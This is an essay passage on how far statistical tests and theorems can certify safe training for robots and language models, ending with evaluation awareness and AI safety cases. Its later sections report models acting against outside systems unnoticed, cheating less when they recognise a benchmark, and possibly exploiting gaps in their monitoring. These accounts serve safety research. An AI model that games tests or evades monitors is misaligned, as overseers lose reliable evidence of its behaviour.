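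Tomilin and colleagues chose ten runs because the confidence interval around the average score narrows quickly up to five runs and slowly after that. This is a reasonable way to measure averages, but it doesn't reveal how often a rare failure ruins a run. It isn't always reliable for averages either. On two of their eight tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, but the next 17 showed much more variation.

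Comparing average scores can also take a hundred runs or more. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that detecting a gain of two percentage points would take about 100 seeds per method, and says that almost nobody runs that many. According to *Position* (2024), reliably identifying the best algorithm takes hundreds to thousands of runs.

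In a simulator, 299 runs can be practical. One of Tomilin and colleagues' methods completes a run of 500 million steps in 13 minutes on a single graphics processor, so 299 runs would take less than three days. Repeating the full training 299 times on a real robot would usually be infeasible.

Tangri and Calliess ran each of their three tasks 20 times. Their guarantee allows 10% of runs to contain an unsafe policy, and they report that Dejavu met this limit on every task. A task would still meet the limit if two of its 20 runs failed. Even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes at least 29 runs without a failure.

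### A million steps without a violation

Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, reported "perfect safety" over a million training steps. A simulated quadrotor had to hover close to the ground without touching it or tilting too far. Before each step, a program called the safety guide predicted the next 15 steps and adjusted the policy's action probabilities only as much as needed to keep the predicted chance of leaving a safe region below 1% at each step.

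The theorem only limits the expected number of unsafe states to 1% of all steps, or 10,000 in a million. An episode ends at a violation or after 250 steps, so if every step carried a 1% risk, only 8% of episodes would last all 250 steps.

Part of the gap between 10,000 and zero arises because the bound assumes the worst-case risk at every time step. Under the guide, the risk can reach 1% only when the policy pushes towards the edge of the safe region, and it is far lower elsewhere. Pfrommer and colleagues also shrank the guide's safe region slightly, so the quadrotor could cross that region's boundary without violating the actual constraint. The theorem's 1% therefore limits the risk of crossing the guide's boundary, while the experiment counted violations of the actual constraint. If positions were normally distributed, for example, shrinking the region by 2.5 standard deviations would reduce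 a 1% risk to less than one in a million.

The evidence for zero violations is also weaker than a million steps suggests. The reported results are the best five of ten runs by average test score, a practice that *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) called potentially misleading. Pfrommer and colleagues don't say whether the million steps come from one run or several, or whether the other five runs had violations. If five runs were clean and the other five all had violations, the upper limit on the share of runs that fail would be 78%, compared with 45% for five clean runs without selection.

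Still, the small number of runs is less of a problem here than for most learners. The guide uses an exact model of how the simulated quadrotor moves and estimates nothing from data, so an unlucky early sample can't introduce errors into that model. The result is therefore believable for this simulator.

### Billions of episodes in theory, ten in practice

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want to be able to stop training at any moment and have a safe policy. Before each update, their algorithm runs $N$ episodes of the current policy to estimate its cost and how the cost would change with each of the policy's $d$ parameters. It then chooses an update that should keep the average cost within the limit. They prove that the new policy is safe with probability at least 1−2δ if $N$ is large enough. The stricter of their two conditions is

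$$N>\frac{2d\,\bar\sigma^2\ln(d/\delta)}{M^2}.$$

$M$ is the safety margin of the update, and $\bar\sigma$ is the largest value an episode could contribute to the estimated effect of one parameter.

In their main experiment, a simulated robot moves among five obstacles. The policy has 800 parameters, episodes have a horizon of 50 steps, and the discount factor is 0.98. If each step has a cost of at most 1 and changing a parameter has an effect of at most 1 on the logarithm of an action's probability, $\bar\sigma$ is about 700. With a margin of 1 and a δ of 0.05, the theorem requires about 7.5 billion episodes per update. For the policy they used, the effect of a parameter can reach at least 10, which raises the requirement to at least 750 billion episodes per update, compared with the 100 they ran.

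Most of the 7.5 billion comes from assuming the worst case at every time step. Squaring $\bar\sigma$ contributes a factor of about 490,000, because the proof allows for episodes in which every step has the highest cost and the strongest effect, all in the same direction. Estimating 800 parameters accurately at once contributes another factor of 800. Correcting for many policies adds much less. At a δ of 0.05, each update has up to a 10% chance of producing an unsafe policy, so the theorem would give no guarantee for the experiment's 1,500 updates as a whole. Guaranteeing with 95% probability that the whole run is safe would less than double the number of episodes needed per update.

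In practice, with ten episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of the policies exceeded the limit, and with 400 none did. Mestres and colleagues suggest that their theoretical requirement may be conservative for this environment, which seems right.

However, their percentages count policies, and the results are less reassuring for whole runs. In the main experiment, 99.96% of policies were safe, which leaves about three unsafe policies over five runs of 1,500 updates. At least one of the five runs therefore included an unsafe policy. The five runs with 400 episodes per update had none, but that result is compatible with up to 45% of runs failing.

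The counts also rely on the algorithm's own cost estimates, so some policies near the limit may be misclassified. Even without discounting, the limit on average cost guarantees only that the robot avoids the obstacles in at least half of its episodes.

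## Assumptions that neither proofs nor test records remove

Sharper inequalities and longer tests can bring a bound closer to an observed rate. But both numbers depend on further premises before anyone can apply them to the robot's next episode. Someone who trusts a theorem relies on this argument:

1. The theorem's assumptions hold for this system.
2. The code does what the theorem describes.
3. The formal constraint captures the harm that people care about.
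4. Training is therefore safe to the stated degree.

Someone who trusts a test record relies on a different one:

1. Past episodes resemble future ones.
2. The testers noticed every violation.
3. Nobody selected the sample for its results.
4. The violation rate is therefore low, within the limit that the sample size supports.

Both arguments are valid, so their strength depends entirely on their premises.

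### From a proof to a safe run

Wrong assumptions can raise the failure rate far above the guaranteed level, as when a misspecified norm caused SafeOpt to fail 13% of the time on one function instead of 1%. Some theorems, however, still hold under a wrong assumption if the bound is loosened by a known amount. SPoRt's bound requires the physics to be the same in testing and in use. If a wet floor makes no movement more than 1.05 times as likely at any step, the bound for the base policy rises by a factor of 1.05²¹, from 0.009 to 0.025. This adjustment works only if the increase in likelihood has a limit. Suppose the robot's movements follow a normal distribution, and on the wet floor it slides a centimetre further on average but varies as much as before. The ratio of the two likelihoods then has no upper limit, and the theorem gives no bound.

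The code may also differ from the theorem. Kueffner and colleagues found a bug that stopped one program from dividing δ as its proof required, and Vignola and colleagues knowingly used far fewer sampled models than their theorem needs. Of the three premises behind a proof, the match between code and theorem is the easiest to check, because programmers can run the code on invented problems with known answers, where a failure harms nobody. Such tests catch common errors but can miss one that appears only in rare conditions, just as 1,000 episodes can miss a rare violation.

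A safety constraint may leave out some of the harm. A robot that never touches the hazard can still knock somebody over. HC-RLHF limits only the average of a cost model's scores, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. No formal statement covers every harm, and a theorem about contact with the hazard is still valuable if contact is the main danger. That argument is convincing for a robot in a fenced yard, but less so for a system that writes text, because nobody has a precise definition of harm in text.

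### From a record to a low rate

Testers can make test episodes representative of future ones by drawing the test conditions at random from the conditions of use, as long as neither those conditions nor the policy changes afterwards. During training the policy changes constantly, so the test record always describes an earlier policy.

The assumption that testers notice every violation has failed in practice. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, several leading AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models under development acted against outside computer systems, sometimes without the developers' knowledge.

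Testers can correct for missed violations if they know what share their monitoring misses. If it catches a share $c$ of violations, ε is at most 0.0030/$c$ after 1,000 episodes without an alarm. That is 0.0033 if the monitoring catches 90% of violations, but 0.30 if it catches 1%. Testers can estimate $c$ by planting violations. If the monitoring catches all 100 that they plant, $c$ is at least 0.97 at 95% confidence. But testers can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of, and the monitoring may be much worse at catching others.

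Selective reporting is easier to prevent. Pfrommer and colleagues reported the best five of ten runs, which weakened an otherwise impressive record. Testers can avoid this by fixing the plan in advance and publishing every result. An outside auditor can check both without knowing anything about the robot's physics.

### Data that only the assumption would make safe to collect

Checking an assumption requires collecting data safely before knowing whether the assumption holds. Suppose a LoSBO user assumes that a robot's clearance changes by at most 5 cm per degree of steering. After one good measurement, this limit allows the robot to turn 3.6 degrees more sharply. Confirming the limit would require measuring clearance at those sharper angles, but the robot may try them only on the assumption that the limit is correct.

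Measurements at settings already known to be safe can refute the limit, for example by showing a drop of 30 cm over three degrees, but they can't confirm it for untried settings. Arguing that the untried settings resemble the tried ones adds another assumption that these measurements can't confirm.

AI companies face the same circular problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training to study model behaviour and test its safeguards. This is sensible because the smaller runs are probably less dangerous. But they are evidence that the large run would be safe only if their results carry over to a larger scale, and the direct way to check that is to do the large run.

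One way to break the circle is to rely on assumptions that engineers can verify without taking the risk. They can read a motor's top speed from its data sheet, or check that a pillar is bolted to the floor, without sending the robot near the hazard. This doesn't work for the norm of an unknown function, which no one can inspect.

Another option is to collect the data in a simulator or under a base policy. Violations in a simulator harm nobody, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is, and checking that takes real data. A base policy provides real data, but only about the actions it takes. Dejavu combines the two, and its guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, but it still needs a base policy that is safe and varied enough.

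A developer can also make the certificate conditional, stating that the robot won't touch the hazard if the slope never exceeds 5 cm per degree and the measurement errors stay within their limit. This statement is true whatever the slope is, but the owner has to judge how likely the conditions are to hold. If the owner is 95% confident in a theorem's assumptions and the theorem has a δ of 0.01, the owner can be at least 94% confident that the run will be safe. Lowering δ to one in ten million raises this only to 95%. Once δ is small, further work on the assumptions can raise the owner's confidence much more than a stricter δ can.

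For a robot, these replies can together justify a good deal of confidence, because engineers can examine its motors, sensors and surroundings separately. A large language model has no comparable parts with data sheets, and its developers often don't know in advance what it might do.

### Bounding the chance of a harmful answer

A language model writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and a program draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the answer to one fixed prompt is harmful. A classifier, a word list or a human judge decides which answers count as harmful.

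The usual approach is to sample answers and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval. If none of the sampled answers is harmful, the interval starts at zero, so sampling can't distinguish a model that never gives a harmful answer from one that does so once in a million answers.

Nazeri and colleagues improve the lower end of the interval by using the model's own probabilities. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5 give 0.001. The program explores part of the tree of possible answers, which branches at every token, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. This total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because unexplored branches could only add to it. It is therefore a lower bound that holds with certainty, without a δ.

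The tree is far too large to explore completely, so the program needs to find harmful branches quickly. It prefers branches where the model's internal activity is closer to its average over 64 harmful example answers than to its average over 64 harmless ones. If this guide is poor, the program finds less, but the bound is still valid. LoSBO uses its Gaussian process in much the same way.

They tried four prompts on two small models, each at ten settings, and allowed both methods 1,000 tokens per test. The tree search found at least one harmful answer in 38 of the 40 tests, and sampling found none. The lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer ranged from about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 in a million. If the true probability were 1.3 in a million, sampling would need about 750,000 answers on average to find a harmful one.

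This is an advance in showing that a model can cause harm, but guaranteeing safety requires an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the paper still uses Clopper-Pearson for that. The prompt with the highest lower bound, a question about robbing a bank, had an upper bound of 0.10, so the true probability could be anywhere from about one in a million to one in ten.

The tree could in principle also give an upper limit, if the program subtracted the total probability of all completed harmless answers from 1. This might work where one short refusal has most of the probability, but it would hardly help with long answers that the model could word in very many ways.

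The results of the experiments also depend heavily on the definition of harm. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed words or phrases. For a prompt about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the list included Scapy, a general networking tool. One answer that counted as harmful said that such hacking is illegal before it named Scapy. A dangerous answer without any of the listed terms would have counted as harmless.

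A human judge could do better than a word list, but the method assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. A judge might flag "The best way to rob a bank is" as harmful, then change their mind on reading "not to try".

The published pseudocode also differs from the argument it is meant to implement. In its final stage, the program extends a promising answer until it becomes harmful, then adds its probability to the total. The pseudocode never removes that answer from the list of candidates, so the program can pick it again, extend it by a token and add its probability a second time. With the 128-token limit used in the experiments, this could inflate an answer's contribution by a factor of up to 128. The program that produced the results may not have this error. Even if it does, the harmful answers it found are possible, so the true probability of a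 harmful answer is still above zero.

The bound covers one prompt and one version of the model, but a user can rephrase the question, and every training update changes the probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues leave the extension to many prompts for future work.

### When a model recognises a test

A language model can sometimes detect from the prompt that someone is testing it, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If this changes its behaviour, its test episodes no longer represent how it behaves in use.

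Suppose a model violates a constraint in 1% of the episodes it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 80% of tests and misclassifies 10% of real episodes as tests, its violation rate is 0.2% in tests and 0.9% in real use. Running more test episodes would only make the estimate of the 0.2% more precise.

Recent measurements show that tests can overstate or understate how safely a model behaves in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57% to 84% of test attempts, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared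 with 5% to 24% of real cases. But they did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test.

How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised the test. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they interpreted it as being about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly.

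Tests are unsafe to rely on if they make models look better than they are, and a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found this effect. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative and chose the statement because it had been the most revealing in earlier tests, so other hints might have less effect.

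Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, its reviewers found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Without one, nobody can correct the measured violation rate for evaluation awareness.

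*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, which is some evidence that the problem is smaller than it seems. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

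Developers can try to make tests more realistic. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models detect particular tests, which could help developers find the ones that most need replacing. But the improvement may not last, since OpenAI says that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Records of real use avoid this problem, but they exist only after people have started using the model.

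Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew what the adjustment should achieve because they had created the difference themselves, but nobody knows this in advance for an ordinary model.

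### Safety cases for training runs

No single test or theorem covers all these premises, so some developers now want to argue for them explicitly. A *safety case* sets out, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems use them to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

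On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training itself. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult.

The guidelines ask for evidence about three kinds of safeguard:

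- **Alignment training** should make the model less likely to misbehave in the first place. Developers should review the training tasks, fix those that reward cheating and track whether models recognise tests. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they should also set blocking thresholds for test recognition.
- **Containment** should limit what a misbehaving model can reach. Developers should repeatedly attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter.
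- **Monitoring** should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the approval process. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Any of the senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check the argument. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

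A statistical certificate gives a limit and the assumptions behind it, but the reader has to judge whether those assumptions hold. Whoever writes a safety case must also defend the assumptions. They can include a certificate as evidence, alongside design reviews, attacks on the safeguards and expert judgement. But there is no formula for combining such different evidence, so the conclusion has no calculated δ. A reviewer who writes a dissenting report may find a false premise that no confidence interval would reveal, but nobody knows how often such reports miss one.

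The guidelines are also circular. They suggest testing containment with models saved partway through frontier training runs, but only after a safety analysis, so developers need some confidence that a model is safe to use before they can test whether the safeguards would contain it.

A safety argument that relies on several safeguards depends less on any one of them. But, as with redundant aircraft software, the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently, which may take too long to test. A shared weakness is plausible. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers think, and such a model could both behave well in tests and exploit gaps in the monitoring.

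Feakins and colleagues had already criticised AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. In their view, developers mostly argue that a system is safe because they tested it and found no problem. Aircraft engineers also rely on test flights, but their safety argument covers design decisions from the beginning. A safety case that omits those decisions can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the criticism by covering decisions during training. But they cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting development into stages with separate safety cases.

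Another critic, thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the guidelines list risks and so miss any that nobody thought of. He also wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would give a more precise estimate of how often a model attempts to misbehave, because attempts are more common than successes.

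In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Later that month, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. Developers would first have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

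Part of the reason is competition. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, for 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It argues that common standards would let a developer pause like this without falling behind its rivals.
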